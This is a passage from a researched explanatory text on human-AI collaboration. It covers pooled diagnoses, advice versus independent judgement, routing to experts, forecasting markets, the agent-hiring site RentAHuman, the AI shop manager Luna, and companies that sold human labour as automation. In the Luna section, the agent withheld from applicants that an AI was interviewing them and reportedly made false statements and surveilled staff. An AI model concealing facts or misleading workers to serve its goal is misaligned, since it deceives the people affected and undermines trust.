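The model gets seven right and the person six. A rule that always chose correctly between them would get nine. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree would get 6.5 on average, which is worse than ignoring the person. To beat the model, the rule has to choose correctly on at least four of the five disagreements.

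If the person had instead been right on questions 1 to 6 and wrong on the rest, no way of choosing between their answers could beat the model. To gain from combining them, the two must make mistakes on different questions, and the rule must pick the right answer often enough. So a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger but redundant one, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out.

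### Physicians and models on 2,133 cases

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this on medical diagnosis. They used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians practise on descriptions of patients. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers asked five language models for their five most likely diagnoses for each of the same cases.

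Before combining the answers, a program had to recognize different wordings of the same disease. It tidied up each phrase and looked for it in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical terms and their synonyms. This worked for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, such as "Chlamydia infection", the program chose the catalogue entry closest in meaning. This second method gave the same result 99.4% of the time when tested on phrases that the search had already matched.

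Each diagnosis then earned one point for ranking first on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. One case describes a 40-year-old woman with chest pain, a cough and a fever, and mentions recent construction in Ohio. Suppose a physician ranks histoplasmosis, a fungal lung infection, first and bronchitis second, while a model ranks pneumonia first and histoplasmosis second. Histoplasmosis comes top with 1.5 points, although only the physician ranked it first.

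The program also multiplied each source's points by a weight. It learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the others. A correct answer raised a source's weight most when the rest of the group had missed it. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases. Mixed groups generally did better than single physicians or single models, even when every source had the same weight.

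The table gives the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis appeared among the top five. The model figures come from the study's preprint, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (2024).

| Who answered | Correct diagnosis listed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, the weakest model | 45% |
| One physician | 51% |
| Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model | 65% |
| All five models | 72% |
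| Five physicians | 78% |

Comparing one physician with one model favours the model, because a physician could stop after a single diagnosis. If only the first diagnosis counts, pooling the models helped less than it appears to in the table. The five models together ranked the correct diagnosis first in 48% of cases, about the same as Claude 3 Opus alone.

Groups that combined physicians and models did better still. Adding one physician improved every model's results, with the weakest model gaining the most and the strongest gaining the least. Adding more physicians helped further. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Adding Llama 2 usually helped a little, even though it was less accurate than the average physician.

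When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, a single physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model, and the pooled answers of five physicians included it 55% to 65% of the time. The strongest model missed the diagnosis in about 34% of cases, so one physician could supply it in at least another 10% of all cases. Models added less to a group of five physicians, who missed the diagnosis in 22% of cases. A model listed it in 17% to 32% of those, or 4% to 7% of all cases.

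Open-ended questions also make it easier to combine answers, because two wrong answers can differ, whereas on a yes-or-no question they are always the same. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to name the same wrong disease than two models were. The catalogue contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers tend to be spread across many of them while right answers accumulate points.

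The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* explains that the researchers simulated the groups, using answers that physicians had already given on their own. None of these physicians worked with a model, so the study measures what pooling could achieve if somebody acted on the combined list. Zöller and colleagues expect a smaller gain in practice, partly because the platform's editors may choose cases for their teaching value and leave out very common or very rare ones.

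### When the combination does worse

Most studies of people working with AI have had less encouraging results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The averages below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means the combination did worse.

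| Combination compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but in most of these experiments the better of the two would have done at least as well alone. In one earlier study, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when the AI has made a mistake only if they are good at the task themselves.

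In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The person decided how to combine the AI's judgement with their own, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about pooling separate answers, as Zöller and colleagues did. On decision tasks, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than either alone when people were creating something, such as a text or an image, although that gain could be due to chance.

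People may need practice to become good at judging AI. A 2026 reanalysis of the same papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that most experiments never told participants whether their decisions were right. Studies that did had somewhat better results. AI explanations were associated with gains in studies that gave this feedback and losses in studies that didn't. The studies also differed in other ways, so only experiments that vary the feedback can show whether it caused these differences.

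A randomized trial from late 2023 shows that people using a model can score well below the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All of them could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders, who did not know which physicians had access to GPT-4, awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final choice and the next steps. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

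The model's score comes from only three runs through the six cases, with a prompt the researchers had refined. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and many had rarely used a chatbot. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial rules out a large benefit from access to the model but not a modest one, and that it did not measure why physicians gained so little. Two possible but untested explanations are that they asked poor questions or that they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

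### Asking separately instead of giving advice

A requester can avoid relying on people's judgement of advice by asking everyone separately. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues studied a simple way to do this, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the system accepts the answer. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

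The researchers simulated this with ten existing sets of yes-or-no decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The difference came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | AI right, person wrong | AI wrong, person right |
|---|---|---|
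| How often this happened | 21% of cases | 13% of cases |
| Person with advice ended up right | 34% | 80% |
| Second person chose the right answer | 71% | 47% |

People given the AI's advice mostly kept their original answer, whether or not it was right. In 100 cases, they disagreed with the AI about 34 times and ended up with the right answer in 17 or 18 of those, hardly better than tossing a coin. A second person brought in to break the tie got about 21 right. The tie-breaker was worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes, because cases that misled the AI often misled people too, but still did better overall because the AI was right in most disagreements.

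Always following the AI would also have settled 21 of those 34 disagreements correctly. On these rounded averages, the tree therefore brought people up to the AI's level but no higher, though results varied between subjects. The tree also had an advantage in the comparison with advice, because it used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the subject.

The tree overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it. It can therefore beat the AI alone only if two people who agree with each other are more reliable than the AI. If each person is right with probability p and everyone's errors are independent, the AI's accuracy must be below

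p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

The limit is about 84% for people who are right 70% of the time, and about 94% for people who are right 80% of the time. If the model is more accurate than that, the requester would do better to leave people out. Hotel reviews are an extreme case, since people judged them correctly only 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. People who took more of the AI's advice on these reviews could have matched or beaten the tree.

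Other studies have found advice more useful. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists made a diagnosis, saw an AI's suggestions and could then revise it. Each specialist corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors. They occasionally abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the suggestions, but every specialist became more accurate overall.

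Shared mistakes weaken a vote, but giving everyone the same AI advice can reduce them. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a cancer-diagnosis experiment, a measure of shared errors was 25.7 among people who had AI help during the task, compared with 47.1 among people without AI. Combining answers also brought a larger gain in the group with AI help. Advice can remove mistakes that many people would otherwise share. Keeping people away from the AI is therefore not always the best way to get varied errors, but it does guarantee that they aren't copying it.

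### Sending only some questions to people

The confirmation tree still needs one person for every case. Under routing, a model answers some questions and only the rest go to people. The simplest version sends people the questions the model is unsure about, just as the earlier system passed uncertain texts from a small model to a larger one. If people cost 50 cents an answer and the model is unsure about one question in ten, routing cuts the cost of human answers from $500 to $50 per thousand questions.

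The model's confidence alone is a crude way to decide which questions to send to people. A question that is hard for the model may be just as hard for a person, as when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell what it shows. The model can also be confidently wrong, for example about a wolf that looks like a dog, and then no person checks its answer. A better method compares the model's chance of being right with a person's chance on the same question.

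Methods that learn to defer estimate these chances from past questions for which the right answer, the model's answer and the people's answers are known. With several experts, the program can also choose whom to ask. Suppose a wildlife survey has a photograph of a rare bird, and a wrong label costs $10 to correct later.

| Who answers | Chance of being right | Expected cost of errors | Fee | Total |
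|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% | $3.00 | $0 | $3.00 |
| Crowd worker | 65% | $3.50 | $0.10 | $3.60 |
| Ornithologist | 95% | $0.50 | $2.00 | $2.50 |

The program sends this picture to the ornithologist. If the model had an 80% chance of being right, the model's total would fall to $2.00 and the program would use the model's answer. For a picture that only requires counting birds, a crowd worker might be right 90% of the time, at a total of $1.10. The best person to ask therefore depends on the question as well as on overall accuracy.

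It is hard to get enough past answers from each person. Zöller and colleagues could not give physicians individual weights for this reason, and the same problem arises in a crowd whose members come and go. The estimates also go out of date when the requester changes models. The confirmation tree doesn't need these records, but it also works better when the people are well chosen. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior experts for the tie-breaks. For people in the least accurate third, adding a tie-breaker from the most accurate third produced results 17 percentage points better than giving them AI advice. With a weak tie-breaker, results were slightly worse than with advice.

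Routing also changes the work that people do. Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that automating routine diagnoses leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones and lets their expertise fade, though they did not test this. A router could also send people a random sample of easy cases, which would give them some routine practice and reveal mistakes the model made with confidence.

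### Do people still improve current models?

The models in Zöller and colleagues' study date from 2023 and early 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. A better model leaves fewer mistakes for people to correct. If a model misses 5% of cases and a person gets 30% of those right, even a perfect rule for combining their answers adds only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. An ordinary rule would add less, because it would sometimes pick the person's wrong answer over the model's right one.

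More recent evidence suggests that people still help on some subjects. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 members beat groups of only people or only models. The models were more accurate individually, but people's answers varied more.

Forecasting is a useful test because nobody can look up the answer in advance. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's estimate of its probability. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) compared these prices with forecasts from an AI system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents in the system search the news and make separate forecasts, and another agent then resolves their disagreements.

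They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Questions | AI | Market price | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, a standard test | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |

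On ForecastBench, adding the crowd's estimate made the AI's forecasts slightly worse. On the heavily traded markets, which were harder to predict, the crowd was more accurate than the AI, and combining their forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The best combination there gave the market about two-thirds of the weight and the AI one-third. If the market's estimate were 80% and the AI's were 60%, the combined forecast would be about 73%.

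The heavily traded markets bring together people who have money at stake and may have information that the AI's news search missed. But traders can use AI models too, so the prices are not purely human judgements. As more traders use them, prices may reflect the models' mistakes, and averaging the market price with an AI forecast would then help less.

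## What happens when an AI agent does the hiring?

In the systems described so far, a person or a company decided to recruit the crowd, even when software posted the tasks. An AI agent can now make that decision. If a user asks for something that requires physical work, the agent can find a person, offer money and check the result. The best-known marketplace for this is RentAHuman, which Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani opened in February 2026. Its software lets an agent handle almost every step of a hire. But people seem to post most of the tasks, and the site has far more registered workers than work.

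### One errand from request to payment

An agent reaches RentAHuman through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to use outside services. RentAHuman gives the agent a list of commands, and the agent picks one and fills in the details. Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, a copy of RentAHuman's instructions for developers, gives the example of a parcel waiting at a post office.

The agent first needs an account. It can register with a name and an email address, or link itself to a human operator, who types a code into the website. It can then search the profiles by skill or hourly rate and write to someone suitable. In the parcel example, it instead posts the errand with a description, an estimate of one hour and a fixed price of $35, and anyone can apply. An agent can request up to 500 people in a single listing.

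RentAHuman can alert the agent's server when somebody applies. The agent reads the applications and accepts one. The client's money goes into escrow, where a third party holds it until the worker has finished. When an agent with a standard account hires a particular person, it receives a link to a checkout page for paying the money into escrow. An agent that can't use a payment card has to pass this link to its owner, who may not have been involved until then. RentAHuman adds an 18% fee to the client's bill, according to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*, so a $35 errand costs $41.30.

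The worker collects the parcel and sends the proof required by the listing, such as a photograph. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, gives the last two steps as checking the proof against the task and releasing the money. The agent can instead open a dispute over the work, which freezes the payment until an administrator decides. If the agent does nothing, the money can go to the worker automatically, which protects workers from an agent that loses track of the job. In one of the developers' examples, the automatic payment happens two days after the deadline.

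The agent handles all of this as a function call, as earlier programs did with Mechanical Turk. Unlike those programs, which could post only the kinds of task their programmers had planned, an agent can write a new kind whenever it gets stuck. The result may take a long time, though, because workers who aren't watching the site learn of new messages by email, and RentAHuman sends each person at most one such email every four hours.

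Owners can limit what their agents do. Sazabi, an agent product that connects to RentAHuman, lets its users switch off the commands that post tasks or spend money. The agent can then search for people but can't hire them.

### Far more profiles than jobs

RentAHuman's home page showed more than 787,000 profiles in December 2026 but no count of finished jobs. Clubic, which saw a counter above 800,000, notes that it doesn't show how many people have earned money. Within days of the launch, The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported over 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active agents, or about a thousand workers for each agent.

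In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) published the first careful count of the work on offer. On 20 February they collected all 303 listings that RentAHuman's public interface returned. Of these, 168 were open, 50 cancelled, 39 assigned, 37 completed and 9 partly filled. RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers at the time, nearly 1,800 per listing.

The home page showed a much higher total that day, 12,049 tasks. This was probably the number of places, because the 303 listings offered exactly 12,049 places between them. A single request for people to follow a social media account could have 500 places.

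Workers may not have been paid even when a task is marked as completed. One of the two researchers applied for a listing that asked people to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid. Escrow doesn't protect applicants in such a case, because the requester gets the work before hiring anyone.

Other people who tried to earn money on the site had similar trouble. A reporter worked there for two days and earned nothing, according to the title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). A $40 task to collect a parcel in San Francisco attracted 30 applicants but was still not done after two days, according to Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human*. In October, iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) described the experience of four registered workers, as reported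 by the Spanish newspaper El País. No AI had hired any of them, some accepted tasks had gone unpaid, and one account held $3.

People do complete some tasks. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a listing in Porto that offered €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. Somebody did it without learning why the requester wanted it. These cases are too few to show how often tasks succeed, but they are consistent with a market that has little paid work.

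The number of profiles also exaggerates what an agent can get done in a particular place. If the 787,000 profiles were spread evenly over the world's population, there would be about one for every 10,000 people, or ten in a city of 100,000. Large cities presumably have many more than this average, and small towns fewer. Many of the people listed might never reply. Gadget Review reports that in the first weeks only 13% of users had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they then needed to receive payment.

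Hiring also costs more than older crowd work. The median price in Mehta and Deshkumar's listings was $25 per worker, although about one listing in seven quoted an hourly rate. With the later 18% fee, $100 would pay for three tasks at that price. The same money buys about 1,200 hate speech labels from people on Prolific. An agent would therefore use RentAHuman for errands it can't do at all, and has little reason to buy answers there that a model can supply.

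RentAHuman may be turning into a more ordinary business. Its profile with the start-up investor Y Combinator lists jobs such as filming household chores to train robots, photographing shops and finding people for a video shoot. According to its developer instructions, agents can't set up its ongoing data-collection programmes through MCP.

Established marketplaces have also opened to agents. Upwork, the freelance market that flash organizations used, launched an MCP server in 2026, and in November it added a service for hiring people who are online and ready to start. Upwork said that clients in early testing typically hired somebody in under 30 minutes, but this figure excludes clients who took more than an hour or gave up. Still, an agent that needs a programmer or a designer may find one there without a marketplace built for agents.

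### Who posts the tasks?

Mehta and Deshkumar classified 303 listings by how they had reached RentAHuman, using the identifier that the server gives each account based on how the client connects. Of these listings, 204 came through the website, 52 through the programming interface and 47 through MCP. The last two groups, 99 listings or about a third of the total, came from programs.

The timing supports this. The median gap between programmatic listings was four minutes, compared with 34 minutes on the website, even though the website had twice as many listings. One MCP account posted 20 tasks under three names, including "Claude", typically 28 seconds apart. Some requesters asked for results at an address that only software on their own computer could read.

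All of this shows that software posted the tasks, but not that an AI agent thought of them. A person can write twenty tasks and have a script or a chatbot submit them. Some listings look more like an agent's own idea. An account named "Cursor Agent", after a coding assistant, posted seven software and design tasks, apparently from inside a program for writing code. Another MCP account posted a request for someone to meet a particular person at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. In both cases, the tasks could have come from an agent acting alone or from an owner having fun.

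A second study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), used RentAHuman's own labels. It collected 981 records on 31 May 2026, 980 from RentAHuman and one from a smaller rival, Human Pages. Removing advertisements and other posts that didn't ask anyone to do anything left 779 tasks. A third market, GoHireHumans, had no tasks at the time.

| | Mehta and Deshkumar | YeckehZaare |
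|---|---|---|
| Date | 20 February 2026 | 31 May 2026 |
| Listings | 303 | 779 |
| Method | How the listing reached the site | Label on the requester's account |
| Programs or agents | 99 (33%) | 72 (9%) |
| Accounts labelled "human" | 300 (99%) | 676 (87%) |

The shares in the fourth row differ mainly because the two methods measure different things. In February, all 99 programmatic listings were labeled "human", so Mehta and Deshkumar would have found no agents if they had relied on the labels. Users or the platform choose the labels, and outsiders can't check them. Some of the 676 listings that YeckehZaare found under "human" may therefore have come from programs too.

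The real share of listings posted by programs may also have fallen. In Mehta and Deshkumar's data, programs posted about 39% of listings in the first five days and 24% in the next eleven. Early users may have been testing their agents because the service was new.

Neither study can show how many tasks an agent decided on by itself. Counting connections to the server includes people who use a script and misses agents that operate the website through a browser. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents", which makes it even harder to separate agents' decisions from people's. In October, a person earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". The requester was Peter Weiler, an artist who wanted to try the platform.

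### What workers have to prove

A requester can check a label by asking five people and comparing their answers, but this doesn't help with most errands, such as collecting a parcel, where sending more than one person is no use. The client has to judge one worker's evidence instead, and an AI agent can't go and look for itself. A worker may have to spend time and give up privacy to provide the evidence the agent asks for, and the price may not account for this.

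YeckehZaare calls these demands the "proof burden". Two paid coders independently read every listing and marked which of 13 requirements it contained, and a third settled their disagreements. The table gives some of the results.

| Requirement | Share of the 779 listings |
|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 57.8% |
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
| Photograph | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
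| Video | 26.6% |
| Use of an outside account | 24.4% |
| Work or evidence on several occasions | 19.4% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |

The study also gives each listing a score from 0 to 5. The listing's most demanding requirement sets the starting score, and the study adds points for several kinds of evidence, for physical action combined with proof, and for public posts or use of an account. The Porto task would start at 3 because it required a video, then gain a point for the walking, for a score of 4. Of all listings, 56.2% scored 4 or 5.

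A high score doesn't mean that a task is abusive. A delivery job that requires couriers to prove their identity and photograph the parcel would score 5, although both requests are reasonable. The coders also didn't separate proof of the work from the work itself, so they counted the courier's journey as a requirement. YeckehZaare chose the scale without testing it on workers, and recommends using the list of requirements rather than the score. Listings that scored 4 or 5 contained 154 different combinations of requirements, and a worker who is happy to send a photograph may be unwilling to post from a personal account.

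Agents may demand more of workers than people do, but the evidence is weak. Of the listings with an agent or bot label, 75.0% required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55.3% of those with a human label. YeckehZaare chose this comparison after looking at the data, and the 72 agent listings came from only 20 displayed names. Thirty of those listings were for research fieldwork, which involves going somewhere. When fieldwork is excluded, the difference could be due to chance. High scores were about equally common in the two groups.

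These figures describe what listings asked for. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks, and nobody recorded what workers sent or whether they got paid.

### Help with things people shouldn't do

Some of the February listings sought help with fraud or deception. Mehta and Deshkumar found requests involving false accounts, impersonation, collecting information about people and places, fake social media activity, getting past login checks and abusing referral offers. Two coders working separately agreed closely on which listings raised security concerns.

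But their category was broad. It included the soft-drink task in Barcelona and a series of requests to call a public library and confirm its opening hours. No one had shown that these requesters meant harm, but the researchers counted such tasks because the same arrangement could be used to collect more sensitive information.

Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using the site for abuse, but only suggestive evidence of agents exceeding what their owners wanted. They found no case of an outsider tricking an agent into hiring someone, although they argue that this is possible. Paying strangers for dubious work also predates AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier studies which found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse.

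An agent could still make the problem worse. Dividing a job into small pieces keeps each one simple but hides the job's purpose from the workers. Someone asked to photograph a building can't tell whether the picture is for a property listing or a burglary. A human organiser who wanted to exploit this would need time to find and brief each helper, while an agent can do both in seconds, at any hour.

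Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that RentAHuman was moderating its listings in those first two weeks. They tried seven simple screening rules, which flagged suspicious listings with only one false alarm. The test was easier than real screening would be, because they wrote the rules after labelling the same listings and because nobody was yet trying to evade them. Still, a platform could stop the most blatant requests with little effort. Mehta and Deshkumar also recommend telling workers whether a person or a program posted a task. Clubic reports that RentAHuman's terms make the client responsible for whatever the agent does.

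### Working for Luna

Managing a person for months is harder than hiring someone for an errand, which takes a few messages. An AI agent called Luna has attempted it at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, took a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The shop opened in April 2026. As of August it had made sales but no profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

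Luna advertised for shop staff on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. Computer science students applied out of curiosity, and Luna sensibly rejected them because they had no retail experience. It did worse when it tried to hire a painter for the shopfront and chose one in Afghanistan.

Some applicants learned that an AI was interviewing them only if they asked. Luna explained that mentioning this in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". An ambitious human recruiter might make the same calculation, but here an agent told to make a profit withheld a fact that applicants would probably have wanted to know before accepting the job.

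The staff have more protection than workers on RentAHuman. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The company said publicly that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone.

Day-to-day organisation gave Luna more trouble than hiring did. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, lists staff schedules among the decisions Luna makes without human approval. But Luna scheduled nobody for the shop's second day and had to email all the employees to ask whether someone could come in. Moneywise reports that Luna also arranged for a technician to meet an Andon Labs employee at the shop early one Sunday, when the employee wasn't due to work.

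The staff also needed permissions that Luna hadn't given them. When two psychiatrists from a Boston hospital visited in June, Luna was offline, and the employee in the shop had no authority to take payment in any form. Buying two mugs took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. A human manager can be absent too, but would normally authorize staff to take payment while away.

### Seventeen late arrivals

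In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee, the first dismissal by an AI manager that the company knew of. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The delay before the dismissal is more informative than the dismissal itself, which news reports emphasized.

Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. For months it gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training but took no step that affected the contract. Eventually people at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. According to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Luna first proposed a formal warning and then dismissal. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

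So people prompted the decision, checked it and put it into effect. In a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs acknowledged that "we had to remind her to act". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, thought a human manager would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. On this evidence, workers have more reason to fear inconsistency from an AI manager than ruthlessness. It may write a rule, ignore it for months and then apply it when somebody mentions it.

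One dismissal in one shop can't show how agents manage people in general. The company that ran the trial also selected most of the published details, and it had expected failures because its business is finding them. But Ynet reports that other workers described having an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting". According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), Luna also made false statements about the shop and monitored its employees.

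### From a small staff to a crowd

According to Pirate Wires, Luna had hired three people by the time of the dismissal. Managing a staff differs from managing a crowd because a shop manager has to remember what happened last month and treat people consistently. A requester on RentAHuman can forget each worker once the job is over, so much of what Luna did badly wouldn't matter there.

An agent should be better suited to the routine work of running a crowd. It can read 500 applications without getting tired, answer questions at night and compare each photograph with the instructions. Cutting each person's coordination time to a few seconds roughly tripled the best group size in the earlier formula for how long a shared job takes. An agent could plausibly cut coordination time that much for simple tasks, if its checks are reliable enough that nobody has to repeat them.

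Complex projects, however, need a leader who understands the whole job, as the flash organizations did. Luna struggled to keep track of a rota and a rulebook with a handful of employees. Ordinary software could take over some of this by storing the schedule and alerting the agent whenever somebody is late three times. The agent would still have to decide what to do, but it wouldn't have to remember to check the records. This would be a partial return to the fixed workflow, with an agent handling the cases the workflow's designer didn't foresee.

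Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, again with a small staff. The agent there, Mona, advertised for baristas, interviewed them by telephone and made the offers itself. The café later passed a labour inspection, which suggests that an agent can meet at least some of an employer's formal duties. Mona was worse at purchasing. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed its odder purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

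The baristas could correct Mona because they worked in the kitchen every day and could see what each order was for. A stranger who accepts one errand from an agent can't see that. Someone given $35 to collect 120 eggs would deliver them, photograph the boxes and never find out that the café couldn't cook them.

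## Who answers for the work, and what are workers and customers told?

Someone who runs an errand for an AI agent may never learn what it was for, and the customer may not find out that a person did the work. Amazon was open about the people behind Mechanical Turk, but a company that builds a product on such labour can present the results as automated. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* gives the nickname for this practice, "fauxtomation", and describes an early case in which X.ai promoted an automated assistant that scheduled meetings by email. In 2016 Bloomberg reported that people were reviewing almost every message the assistant received.

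### Products sold as automatic

The shopping app Nate promised that customers could buy from any online shop with a single tap, and that AI would choose the size, fill in the billing and delivery details and confirm the order. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million. In February 2020, an investor's employee asked him how often a person had to step in. According to a civil complaint by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2025), Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time for Nate's target customers. The complaint alleges that people were placing virtually every order by hand at the time.

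Federal prosecutors charged Saniger with securities and wire fraud in April 2025. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he used hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre and told staff that the automation rate was a trade secret. The SEC also alleges that engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and that Nate gave priority to investors' later orders. In autumn 2021 Nate built simple bots to handle some orders. An earlier press report, quoted in Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'*, put the share of orders handled manually that year at 60% to 100%.

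When a news article questioned the technology in June 2022, Saniger allegedly said that Nate used people to complete purchases only in certain "edge cases". The company closed in January 2023. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the court set a conference for 5 November 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026). The law firm describes the case as the first about a company's AI claims to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

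Presto Automation sold restaurants a system for taking drive-through orders. Between October 2022 and May 2023, it claimed in five filings that the system eliminated human order taking. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), software turned the customer's speech into text, and a worker elsewhere, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order. Software then read the confirmation aloud. Workers entered every order in the original version and about 70% of orders in a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023.

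Presto also told investors that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention. It was counting only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order typed by a worker in the Philippines still counted as automatic. After learning of the SEC's investigation, Presto disclosed the workers and said they were there to ensure accuracy. In January 2025 it accepted an SEC order to stop breaking the rules, without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no civil penalty. Presto had also announced a version that, according to Restaurant Dive, passed an order to restaurant staff only when the software couldn't complete it.

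The facts are less clear for Just Walk Out, Amazon's system for shops without checkouts. Cameras and sensors track what each customer takes, and the receipt arrives after the customer leaves. According to Retail Insight Network, the news site The Information reported that in mid-2022 the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 20 to 50.

Amazon (2024) denied that anyone watched live video to produce receipts and said that staff labelled shopping data to improve the software. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, told Del Rey (2024, *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*) that people check some receipts before customers get them, when the software has low confidence. He called this a small share but would not give a number. He said that staff had also labelled many transactions afterwards as training data in the early days of the larger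 shops. He thought that 700 sounded high.

Both accounts could be largely right. The Information's figure may include both labelling recordings after a sale, which produces training data, and checking receipts before they go out, which supplies an answer. One sale could also need several reviews, so the figure doesn't mean that people checked 70% of sales. Amazon could settle the matter by publishing the share of receipts that people check. In April 2024 it announced that it was removing the system from its US grocery shops, saying customers there wanted a running total as they shopped. It has since decided to close its Go and Fresh shops, but it says the system runs in more than 360 locations owned by other businesses.

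Investors care about hidden labour because it limits how fast a product can grow. If people place every order, doubling the orders takes about twice as many people, whereas software can handle the increase at little extra cost. Nate's bots came just before the holiday shopping season, when orders would rise.

Both US cases are about what the companies told investors, but customers also had reasons to want the truth. Nate's shoppers thought they were giving their details to a program, when a stranger was typing them into a website. Knowing that people are involved can also change how customers behave. One Chorus user who had sent threats apologized after learning that people were reading them.

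### Ghost work

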